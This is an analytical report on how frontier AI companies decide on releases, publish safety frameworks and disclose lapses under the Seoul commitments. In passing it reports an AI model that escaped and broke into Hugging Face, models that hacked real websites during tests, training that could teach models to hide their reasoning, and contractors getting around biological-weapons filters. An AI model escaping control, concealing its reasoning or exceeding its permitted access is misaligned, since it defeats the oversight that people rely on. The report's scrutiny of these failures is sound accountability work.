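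The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework gave three examples of bodies that might approve the company's response when a model came close to a threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework did not say which council would handle which decision, or whose view would prevail if two of them disagreed.

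Later revisions had not settled this by the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that it "remains unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". It recommended that the company establish clear authority over decisions, appoint an executive risk officer and introduce independent audits.

Google may have good answers internally. A company of that size has detailed approval procedures, and its staff presumably know whose signature they need. But paragraph VII promises public transparency about how the companies carry out paragraph VI, and "who can stop a release?" is about the simplest question anyone could ask under it. Publishing the answer would not help a competitor or a terrorist.

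### Microsoft, G42 and Naver

Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, staff send test results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme. Staff must argue in the recommendation that safeguards have reduced the risk to a low or medium level and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers "or their delegates" then make the final decision. A company with so many products has to delegate, but this means outsiders cannot tell how senior the decision-maker will be. Microsoft also subjects the framework to its existing internal audit and board oversight, which serve as something like a third line of defence.

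G42's Frontier AI Governance Board is a committee, not the company's board of directors. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. They review safety procedures and risk assessments, investigate possible breaches of the framework and handle cases that staff escalate. Judging by their titles, none of the four is mainly responsible for launching products, so the committee resembles a second line of defence. The framework also provides for internal audits.

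Naver's framework of June 2024 leaves the final decision to the board of directors or its risk management committee. A unit called the Future AI Center first brings teams together to discuss the risks of AI systems, and a working group on risk management then chooses which issues to raise with the board. The working group is the weak point, because the directors can only decide on the issues it raises.

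The table shows the arrangements at these six companies and the date of each framework version it describes. A dash marks a role that is not clear from the framework.

| Company | Decides | Advises or reviews | Audits | Role of the board of directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal experts and colleagues, usually with some outsiders | Regular internal review; yearly outside check of procedures | Hears afterwards; must approve, with the Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
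| OpenAI (April 2025) | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | Safety Advisory Group | – | Committee oversees; board can reverse decisions |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | An "appropriate" body, not identified | Several councils | – | – |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Executive officers or their delegates | Staff who prepare the recommendation | Internal audit | General oversight |
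| G42 (February 2025) | Frontier AI Governance Board, a committee of managers | – | Internal audits | – |
| Naver (June 2024) | Board or its risk management committee | Future AI Center and a working group | – | Makes the final decision |

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared all twelve frameworks with the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found no commitment to involve internal audit in seven, which is consistent with the gaps in the audit column. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer. For many companies, the researchers could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto.

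### Amazon, Meta, NVIDIA, xAI, Cohere and Magic

The other six companies mostly describe their arrangements more briefly. Meta's and xAI's arrangements may have changed since the 2025 versions described here.

At Amazon, the testing team reports any model that crosses a threshold to the chief security officer, the company's lawyers and the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers. The developers apply the safeguards, and senior leaders review whether the safeguards work. The senior vice president has the strongest interest in launching the model and is among the first to hear that it is dangerous, though the security chief and the lawyers can provide some challenge.

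Meta gives the decision to "a leadership team", which can ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve the release. Meta does not list the team's members. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that Meta establish a way to audit its framework.

NVIDIA claims a stronger arrangement, in which separate risk management teams have the authority to intervene in development schedules and launch decisions. This is close to what a second line should be able to do, but NVIDIA does not name the teams or say whether "intervene" means they can stop a launch or only object to it.

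In its 2025 framework, xAI said it intended to give each major risk an owner, for example one person for weapons of mass destruction and another for loss of control over its models. This is a good first step, and Campos and colleagues also recommend risk owners. But an owner needs a procedure to follow, and the Future of Life Institute found none at xAI that linked a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

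Cohere mentions a role similar to that of a risk officer, according to Stelling and colleagues, but does not describe it in any detail.

Magic's engineers run the tests with help from outside advisers. The company has no second or third line, which is understandable given its small size, but the engineers must tell the leadership and the board immediately if a model exceeds the thresholds. The board, unlike Larkfield's, therefore hears about a bad result at the same time as the managers. A designated member of staff also reports to the board every quarter on how the company is carrying out its policy.

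### Staff, time and computing power

The companies also promise "sufficient resources" in paragraph VI. Anthropic's policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", but does not include a budget or a number of staff. Overseeing how others allocate money also gives the officer less power than controlling it would.

The list of past changes at the end of Anthropic's policy is more informative. Anthropic used to promise a full round of tests after three months of improvements to an existing model. In October 2024 it extended this to six months, because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones. Anthropic may have wanted better tests, or it may have promised more than its staff could do well and changed the promise instead of hiring more people. Both could be true, and an outsider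 would need the staff numbers to tell.

OpenAI has published a more useful figure: its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power a training run needs, so roughly a sixth of the total goes on monitoring. According to Constantin, the system checks every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The company could have used this expensive computing power to train or sell models, so the figure is good evidence of a real sacrifice, although it covers only one safeguard.

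Companies can also give safety work more time. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first large stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks so that engineers could develop better safeguards. It would also move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) also reports that OpenAI said it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

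News reports differed on what Anthropic had stopped. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, not a delay in training one. A company loses sales immediately if it holds back a finished model, but may not feel the effect of starting training six weeks late for months.

A hundred extra engineers would make much more difference to a safety team of fifty than to one of a thousand. Their effect also depends on the amount of work, which at Anthropic includes monitoring its own developers and AI systems, testing for several kinds of danger and writing long reports. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Until it does, Anthropic could move the engineers back without breaking its policy,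 provided that the officer considered the remaining resources sufficient.

xAI is at the other extreme. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. An outside search could miss people who work on safety under other titles, but xAI could easily disclose such a team if it has one.

### Whether a named body is a working one

A company can easily name a committee, but Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do. Several events at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 support this warning.

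In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told The Next Web, a technology news site, that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

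The two accounts differ less than they appear to. Neither side disputes that different people now lead the work on different risks, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team*. This division could improve the expertise available on each risk. The original article raised the concern that no single team would see all the risks together, and OpenAI in effect answered that Jain would. She may well do so, but OpenAI had not previously named the executive this work reports to. Anyone relying on the published framework would have known about the Safety Advisory Group but not who led the staff that supplied its evidence.

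At the time of the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had an advisory group and a board committee, but the company was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. More reviewers might not have helped if they had relied on the same estimate. They would have needed the authority to ask what would happen if it was wrong, and the habit of doing so.

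Anthropic had a comparable failure that lasted much longer. In May 2025 it released its first models with filters to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 the filters did not run on conversations with outside contractors who rated the models' answers for the company. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record-keeping, so nobody could find the suspicious conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts.

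Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer throughout those eleven months and had expanded the officer's duties in October 2024. The failure shows that someone can be responsible for a safeguard on paper without having a reliable way to find out whether it is on. It doesn't prove that the officer was careless, since a senior executive cannot personally inspect every setting. Checking is a job for internal auditors, who could compare the list of places where people could use the models with the list of places where the filters were running, without needing to understand biology.

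There is also evidence on the other side. OpenAI held back training when its tests of Astra gave a worrying result. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, at least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report, which includes its experts' reasoning, and a wider group of staff receives a version with as little removed as possible. If the chief executive approved a bad argument, colleagues who could recognise it as bad would see it.

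Companies could give better evidence without publishing minutes of meetings. Once a year, they could disclose how often each body met, how many releases it delayed or changed, and how many times leaders went against its advice. A committee that had never changed anything might be overseeing very careful colleagues, but if it had reviewed thirty releases without asking for another test, the company's board would have good reason to ask why.

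## Which signatories published a safety framework

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a safety framework for severe risks, so outsiders can compare decision-making only at those companies. Failing to publish a framework is more serious than publishing a report late, because the framework was meant to prove that a company develops its models responsibly. A company without one may still test its models carefully, but it hasn't provided that proof.

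### The record of all twenty

In December 2025, METR's index listed twelve companies with a published framework and six with nothing. IBM and Samsung were in neither group because both had published documents of a different kind. METR does not endorse the documents it lists, so a listing shows only that a framework exists.

The last column of the table gives the latest evidence for each company. A company whose latest evidence is from December 2025 may have changed its position since.

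| Signatory | Document | First published | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By the deadline** | | | |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Late 2023 | Version 2, April 2025; rewrite begun in 2026 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 2024 | Updated by June 2026 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 2024 | In METR's index, December 2025 |
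| Naver | AI Safety Framework | June 2024 | In METR's index, December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | In METR's index, December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | In METR's index, December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | In METR's index, December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Now the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 |
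| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | In METR's index, December 2025 |
| **Around the deadline or later** | | | |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | In METR's index, December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | Now the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 |
| **Something else** | | | |
| IBM | Summary of existing AI governance | February 2025 | General framework only, July 2026 |
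| Samsung | On-device AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | No severe-risk framework in METR's index, December 2025 |
| **Nothing** | | | |
| Mistral AI | – | – | Still nothing, June 2026 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | – | – | Still nothing, June 2026 |
| 01.AI | – | – | Nothing, December 2025 |
| Inflection AI | – | – | Nothing, December 2025 |
| MiniMax | – | – | Nothing, December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | – | – | Nothing, December 2025 |

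The deadline seems to have worked, at least for a while. Five companies published their first framework in the month it was due, and xAI published a draft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) counts twelve available frameworks by March 2025. The number was still twelve that December. xAI had finished its draft by then, but the companies without a framework, which had no further deadline after the summit, had still not published one.

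Companies that published on time could also fall short on other parts of the commitments. Nine days after the deadline, the non-profit watchdog The Midas Project (2025) judged that ten of the original sixteen signatories had failed to fulfil at least one part, including Meta, which had published a framework. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists the same tracker's results as six companies that had met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short. This is consistent with the table, in which six of the original sixteen did not have even a draft framework for severe risks in February 2025.

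### How much a document must contain to count

Some of the twelve published frameworks do not contain everything that the signatories promised.

METR checked the frameworks for nine common elements, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting a release and rules on how often to test. Six companies' frameworks had all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's had only four, which covered protecting model weights, safeguards, accountability and updating the policy. It had no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting development or release. The harms it covers include malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, which are mostly not the mass-casualty risks that the ministers in Seoul gave as examples.

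Naver's and Nvidia's frameworks also lacked capability thresholds. The Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold, so this alone does not put a company in breach. But a strict reader could exclude Cohere from the group that published a framework, and a generous one could argue that IBM belongs in it. "Twelve of twenty" therefore counts the documents that METR recognises as safety frameworks, and fewer than twelve fully deliver what the companies promised.

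### IBM's summary of existing practice

IBM published its response, *Trustworthy AI at scale*, on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit. It states that IBM's existing governance "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". It describes the company's ethics principles, its internal governance programme and a guide to using Granite, its family of AI models. The guide has four steps: preparing data, training the model, testing it for vulnerabilities and improving it with feedback. Much of the rest lists partnerships and free software tools.

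IBM's statement contains no thresholds for severe risks and no promise to hold a model back, so readers cannot tell what IBM would do about a dangerous model. If Granite broke into four of the ten mock waterworks, for example, they could not work out from the statement whether that was too many or who would have to stop the release.

IBM may have thought that such thresholds had little to do with the models it sells to banks, telecoms companies and hospitals. That could be right, but the statement doesn't include this argument. In July 2026, IBM's website still described a general framework for responsible technology.

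### Samsung's framework for devices

Samsung has a five-page document titled *AI Safety Framework*, which covers AI that runs on consumer electronics. The company tests each model for problems such as toxic language, bias and untruthfulness, and its red team attacks the models to find security flaws. If the testers find a problem, the developers can retrain the model or choose a safer one, and the testers then check again.

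This is a sensible process for the AI in a phone or a refrigerator. But Samsung does not identify any severe risk or set a level of risk at which it would refuse to release a model.

Samsung may have been judging its AI Safety Framework against a different pledge. In *AI Ethics*, a web page last updated in June 2026, Samsung says it joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge and fulfilled it in February 2025, partly by announcing the framework. The page does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Business Pledge does not require thresholds, so Samsung's framework could well satisfy it, but the two governments still list Samsung as a signatory of the stricter Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

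### xAI's draft and its final version

xAI had a draft framework ready on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened (xAI, 2025). Whether this met the deadline depends on whether a draft counts.

xAI's draft was eight pages long and more specific than many finished frameworks. xAI listed the tests it might use and planned to consider its safeguards adequate only if the model's results stayed within set limits. One test consists of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists scored 22.1% on average in their own areas, and the best AI models of January 2025 scored 35.4%.

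But xAI had not chosen the limits. It wrote "X%" for the virus test, with 15% as an example, and left the other limits open in the same way. The draft also applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover any model that xAI was then selling or training. Paragraph II of the Seoul commitments requires companies to set out their thresholds, and the draft did not meet that requirement. xAI is best described as having shown its intentions on time but missed the deadline for a framework.

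xAI promised an updated version within three months. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported on 14 May that this date had passed too, as The Midas Project had pointed out. The final version came out on 20 August, more than six months after the summit.

In that version, xAI covered its current models and set two actual limits. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time when a test pressures it to. The first limit measures how often the safeguards fail rather than the model's knowledge, which fits the pledge in paragraph IV to keep the remaining risk below a threshold. The second is hard to defend as a safety standard, since a model could lie 49% of the time and pass. xAI still listed the virus test but no longer gave even an example limit for it, and it set no numerical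 threshold for cyberattacks.

xAI replaced this document with a new framework on 31 December 2025. The latest version, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026, takes much of its terminology from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. So xAI now has a framework for the models it actually releases, and of all the signatories that missed the deadline it has moved furthest.

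### Can a company say that it builds no frontier models?

The one fairly good legal argument for a signatory without a framework is that its models are too far behind the leading models to meet the commitments' definition of frontier AI, so it has nothing to publish.

This is plausible for Samsung. A model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to match the best models in a data centre, so it would be unreasonable to require a detailed plan for preventing its use in designing a pandemic pathogen.

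As a general excuse, though, the argument would exempt too many companies. Read literally, the definition covers only the few companies that have the best models at any given time. Naver, G42 and Magic would probably all have been exempt, yet all three published frameworks. It would also mean that the two governments worked to collect signatures from companies that had promised nothing.

The definition can also exclude dangerous models, because "frontier" is relative to the most capable models available. A model that trails the leaders in 2026 may be more capable than any model that existed when the companies signed in May 2024. If it can help someone make a biological weapon, it is no safer because a competitor's model can do so more easily.

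A framework is also useful before a company has a dangerous model, because it sets out in advance what the company would do about one. Magic, for example, promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing any frontier coding models it might later build. METR has written an example framework for "pre-frontier" developers. Such a developer could publish a page or two explaining why its current models fall short of the frontier, how it checks this, and at what point it would start testing for severe risks.

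The argument is especially weak for Mistral AI, because it would be awkward for the company to market its AI as frontier to customers while telling the public that it has no frontier AI to report on. Mistral writes in its proposals for European policy that it has "built a frontier AI company in Europe", and its *Do you have a Code of Conduct?* describes the company's mission as putting "frontier AI into everyone's hands". Companies use "frontier" loosely in marketing, so these statements do not prove that Mistral's models meet the Seoul definition.

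The Future of Life Institute found in its July 2026 report card that Mistral had still not published a framework and recommended that it do so. The institute judged that Mistral's leaders "consistently" play down the risks of frontier AI, which may explain the lack of a published framework better than any reading of the definition. Besides the Seoul commitments, Mistral has signed the EU code of practice, under which developers of the models that pose the greatest risks also agree to write a safety framework.

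### The Chinese signatories

None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, compared with nine of the eleven American ones. MiniMax and 01.AI signed too late to be expected to meet the deadline, but METR's index still listed no framework from either company ten months later.

Outsiders' most common explanation is that Chinese companies leave safety to the state. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said Z.ai defers entirely to government guidance on the most extreme risks, and called this "complete passivity".

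There is a reasonable case for deferring. Under rules from August 2023, Chinese companies must register many public-facing generative models with the authorities and pass a security assessment before release. An American company that wrote its own framework in 2024 faced no comparable check. A Chinese executive could fairly argue that a voluntary document, which the company can rewrite at any time, deserves no more credit than a compulsory test.

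The two cover different risks. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. To pass the assessment, a company must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects people's rights. A model could meet these requirements and still be capable of hacking a water utility. A national standard from April 2025 adds detailed requirements for 31 kinds of risk, but these also mainly concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability.

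The timing also makes this explanation less of an excuse. The rules had been in force for nine months when Zhipu signed, and for about eighteen when MiniMax and 01.AI did. All three companies promised to publish a framework knowing what the state already required of them.

China's domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of December 2024, may have reduced the pressure on Chinese companies to publish frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that the pledge resembled the Seoul text, with similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation. It suggested that more Chinese signatures in Paris could help companies around the world converge on the same practices. Two more Chinese companies did sign, but neither has published a framework yet. A July 2025 revision of the domestic pledge added a promise to strengthen the assessment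 of misuse risks in "frontier fields".

Chinese companies have an existing framework they can copy. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published one for developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risks, and it covers biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. Z.ai could adapt it in much less time than the first companies needed to write theirs.

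Z.ai's disclosures are mixed. Unlike xAI and Mistral, it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute found that it had some meaningful measures for responding to incidents and reducing threats from AI used inside the company. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, also signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. This makes indifference a less convincing explanation for the missing framework. The company may have more safety procedures than it has published, as Chinese developers sometimes do. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking abilities without releasing the results.

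Home country cannot fully explain which signatories published a framework. In South Korea, Naver published one but Samsung did not, and in the United Arab Emirates, G42 did but the Technology Innovation Institute did not. Among the Chinese developers that the Future of Life Institute grades, signing made no visible difference to publication. Z.ai signed the commitments while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, and the institute advised all three to publish a full safety framework.

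## What companies report about keeping to their frameworks

Outsiders rarely see test results or internal decisions, so they mostly have to rely on a company's own reports to judge whether it follows its safety framework. Anthropic has admitted several times that it fell short of its own rules or safeguards. None of the other signatories seems to have published a comparable admission about its framework, but that doesn't mean they have all followed theirs.

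### The two duties

Under paragraph VII, signatories have to be open about "the implementation" of the first six paragraphs, which involves more than publishing a framework. The company with the waterworks test would also have to report that it ran the test, that the model got into four of the ten, and what the company did next.

The second duty, set out in the preamble, is that a company whose approach changes has to "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". Replacing the old framework on its website with a new one would not be enough, because readers would have to find the differences themselves and guess the reasons.

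Neither duty has a deadline or a required format. A company could report before it releases a model, a month afterwards or once a year, and in each case claim to have kept its promise.

### How far the exceptions reach

Paragraph VII's exception for commercial secrets requires a company to weigh those secrets against the benefit to society. The paragraph's other exception, for risk, does not require any such weighing, at least on the most natural reading of AGORA's copy of the text. Almost any detail about a safeguard could help an attacker slightly, so a company could use the risk exception to withhold a great deal.

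The main limit on both exceptions is the phrase "except insofar as", which lets a company withhold only the harmful part. The waterworks company could keep secret how its model broke in, but it would still have to publish that it did. The exceptions also don't let a company withhold information just because it is embarrassing. It's hard to see how a terrorist or a competitor could use the news that a company ran a test late, or that its chief executive overruled the safety staff.

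Anthropic has used almost the same two exceptions. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed some text because publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, and other text because the public benefit did not justify revealing commercially sensitive information. It let METR and an internal review team see the removed text and comment on whether the cuts were appropriate.

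The company's later rules are looser. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows it to remove material from a Risk Report for reasons that include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, and the list is open-ended. Legal duties and privacy are sensible additions, although paragraph VII mentions neither. The exception for intellectual property is more of a problem, because the company does not promise there to weigh its secrets against the public benefit. But it promises to disclose every cut and to try to give a brief reason, so readers will know that something is missing.

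Anthropic removed all details of one incident from its August 2026 Risk Report. Claude, in its published review of the report, ranked that incident among the most informative about whether the company's models behave as intended. According to The Next Web, Claude argued that the company could have published an abstract version instead. If that is right, paragraph VII required the abstract version, because its exception to transparency applies only "insofar as" disclosure would disproportionately increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

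### System cards, risk reports and change logs

Most reporting comes in system cards, also called model cards, which companies publish for individual models. For example, OpenAI reported in its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, that it treated the model as "High" in biology and, for the first time with any release, in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the cybersecurity threshold, but it activated the safeguards. Readers can compare that decision with OpenAI's framework.

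A system card mostly covers a single model at the time of its release, so it is a poor source for checking whether the company kept enough safety staff for the rest of the year or whether a safeguard stopped working three months later.

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic has to discuss noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from those in the previous report, any goals it missed, and its decisions to start using certain models internally between reports. These reports are the closest thing any signatory has to a regular account of whether it followed its framework. However, the company writes them itself, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the automated R&D section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

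Change logs are the simplest of these documents and help companies meet the preamble's duty to explain changes. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, usually with a marked-up comparison, and lists the main changes. It also logs corrections to some of its reports. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its staff had attacked only one key component of a monitoring system to look for weaknesses. Without the log, readers of the first version would have kept thinking the test covered more than it did.

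Noncompliance reports, in which a company states that it did not follow its framework in some respect, are the rarest type of document. Anthropic has not promised to publish one for every breach. If it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, its policy requires it to notify the board promptly, but it only "may" notify the public. Paragraph VII seems to call for more, since a failure to follow the framework is clearly a fact about implementation.

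### Anthropic's four lapses of October 2024

Anthropic published its first noncompliance report with version 2.0 of its policy, after reviewing how well it had followed version 1.0. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists "a small number of instances" in which it had not met the full letter of the policy.

| Subject | Lapse | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month interval ended | It extended the interval to six months |
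| Tests of autonomy | It replaced the tasks in the policy without amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required | It removed the ambiguity |
| Getting the best from the model | Some tests left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts | It began tracking such gaps |
| Safety margin | It did not design its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin for further scaling that the policy mentioned | It replaced the margin with a more general requirement |

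The third lapse matters most, because testers who don't draw out a model's full abilities will underestimate it. A model might break into two mock waterworks if it gets one attempt at each, and four if it gets ten. Anthropic thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models, and that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded by changing the rule. Some of those changes were reasonable. It used the three extra days to improve the tests, and it admitted that nobody could yet predict a sixfold margin with confidence. But a company that relaxes a rule every time it breaks one will end up with a clean record whether or not it becomes safer. Anthropic concluded from the review that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking whether it followed them.

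### The failures Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Anthropic made much more serious admissions in its August 2026 Risk Report. For eleven months, its biological weapons filters did not run on contractors' conversations, which amounted to about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. Many of the vendors that supplied the contractors could not have screened out people trying to make even known weapons, the easier of the two kinds in Anthropic's policy.

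Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors and staff had typed and look for misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people were supposed to ask for dangerous things. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

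This is only partly reassuring. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that someone planning an attack could probably have found work with a vendor, and that a red-teaming job would have given them the access they needed. Red-teaming is also the best cover for asking dangerous questions, and staff read only 30 of the roughly 380 flagged transcripts from those exercises.

A second failure involved the same platforms. Anthropic learned of it only when an outsider reported in April 2026 that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The flaw had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of the report.

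In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes several further failures. In one, AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic let its training process grade the models' written reasoning, which could teach them to hide their thinking. Mowshowitz also criticises tests in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

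Whether these failures broke Anthropic's framework depends partly on the version. Under version 2.0 and its successors, Anthropic could apply weaker safeguards to internal users and trusted outsiders only if it controlled their access and monitored them. For the contractors, the faulty setting had turned off the record of flagged conversations, so Anthropic seems to have fallen short of this rule. Version 3.0 replaced the rule in February 2026, while the gap was still open. Since then, Anthropic has promised either to keep its safeguards as described in its last Risk Report or to report noteworthy deviations, so it can comply by reporting a deviation.

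Anthropic also corrected the conclusions of its February report, which had overlooked the contractors' platforms entirely. The company now rates the risk its models posed at that time as "low" instead of "very low".

### Whether any other signatory has admitted a lapse

In August 2026, The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other companies have acknowledged safety failures. OpenAI, for example, admitted it had misjudged the model that broke into Hugging Face, but did not say it had broken its framework.

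Fortune (2026) reported in July that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, and the founder of The Midas Project both believed the model had met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires safeguards even during development. Calvin publicly asked whether OpenAI disputed that the model was Critical.

OpenAI had already denied a different accusation in February. Its framework requires special safeguards against models that deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex should have had these safeguards before its release because OpenAI was treating it as High in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework and that the model's system card clarified the intended meaning, but it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

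OpenAI may well be right about what it meant, but it published this clarification with the model whose release depended on it, so nobody outside the company could have held it to that meaning beforehand. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2024, when an ambiguous passage may have required it to amend its policy before changing a test. Anthropic listed the case among its lapses, whereas OpenAI used the ambiguity in its defence.

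xAI has not published a noncompliance report either, although anyone could see that it had missed its own deadline for updating its draft framework. Outsiders can easily catch a company that misses a public date, but they have little chance of catching one that skips a test.

### What an admission is worth

A company can admit a lapse only if it has found one, which usually requires records, someone who compares them with the rules, and managers who want to hear the result. Anthropic's admission that it was three days late is good evidence that someone at the company was tracking the deadline.

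A company that admits no lapses may have followed every rule, never checked whether it did, found a problem and kept quiet, or written a framework too vague to break. Larkfield has no date for its next policy review, so it could go years without a lapse to report.

The first explanation is unlikely to be true of all the other companies. They test new models every few months, under pressure to release them, using methods that are still changing. At least one of them has probably finished a test late or left out a technique.

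Admissions can also mislead. A company chooses what to disclose, and it may list trivial lapses to draw attention away from a serious omission. The August report moderately improved Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them. He made this conditional on the company not having left out the worst. An admission also does not prove that a company's checks work well. Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months, and the company published a Risk Report during that time without noticing. It concluded from the discovery that other, similar problems were more likely to exist.

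Publicity also discourages companies from disclosing their failures. Anthropic's disclosure led to headlines about bioweapon filters, while a company that had the same fault but never looked for it would have drawn none. Anthropic said it published these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. Those developers would have more reason to publish what they found if customers and governments were at least as suspicious of a long silence as of an admitted failure.

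### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute over reporting concerns Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Google called this version "experimental", let anyone use it for free, and claimed that it beat its competitors by "meaningful margins" on standard tests.

Google gave two explanations. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, the head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was experimental, according to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI.

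Google published the six-page model card on 16 April, along with a "preview" version that was essentially the same model. Fortune (2025) quoted an AI governance expert who had called the card "meager" and "worrisome". The card did not mention outside testers until 28 April, when Google added a reference to them without naming them. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* found that the technical reports that followed, up to June, did not name them either.

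On 29 August, PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive. News reports called its 63 signatories UK parliamentarians, which is accurate only in a broad sense, because more than a third sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked the company to define deployment as public access, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to say which governments and outside groups test each model.

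Google told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, only after releasing it. The company had not previously answered journalists who asked whether the institute was involved.

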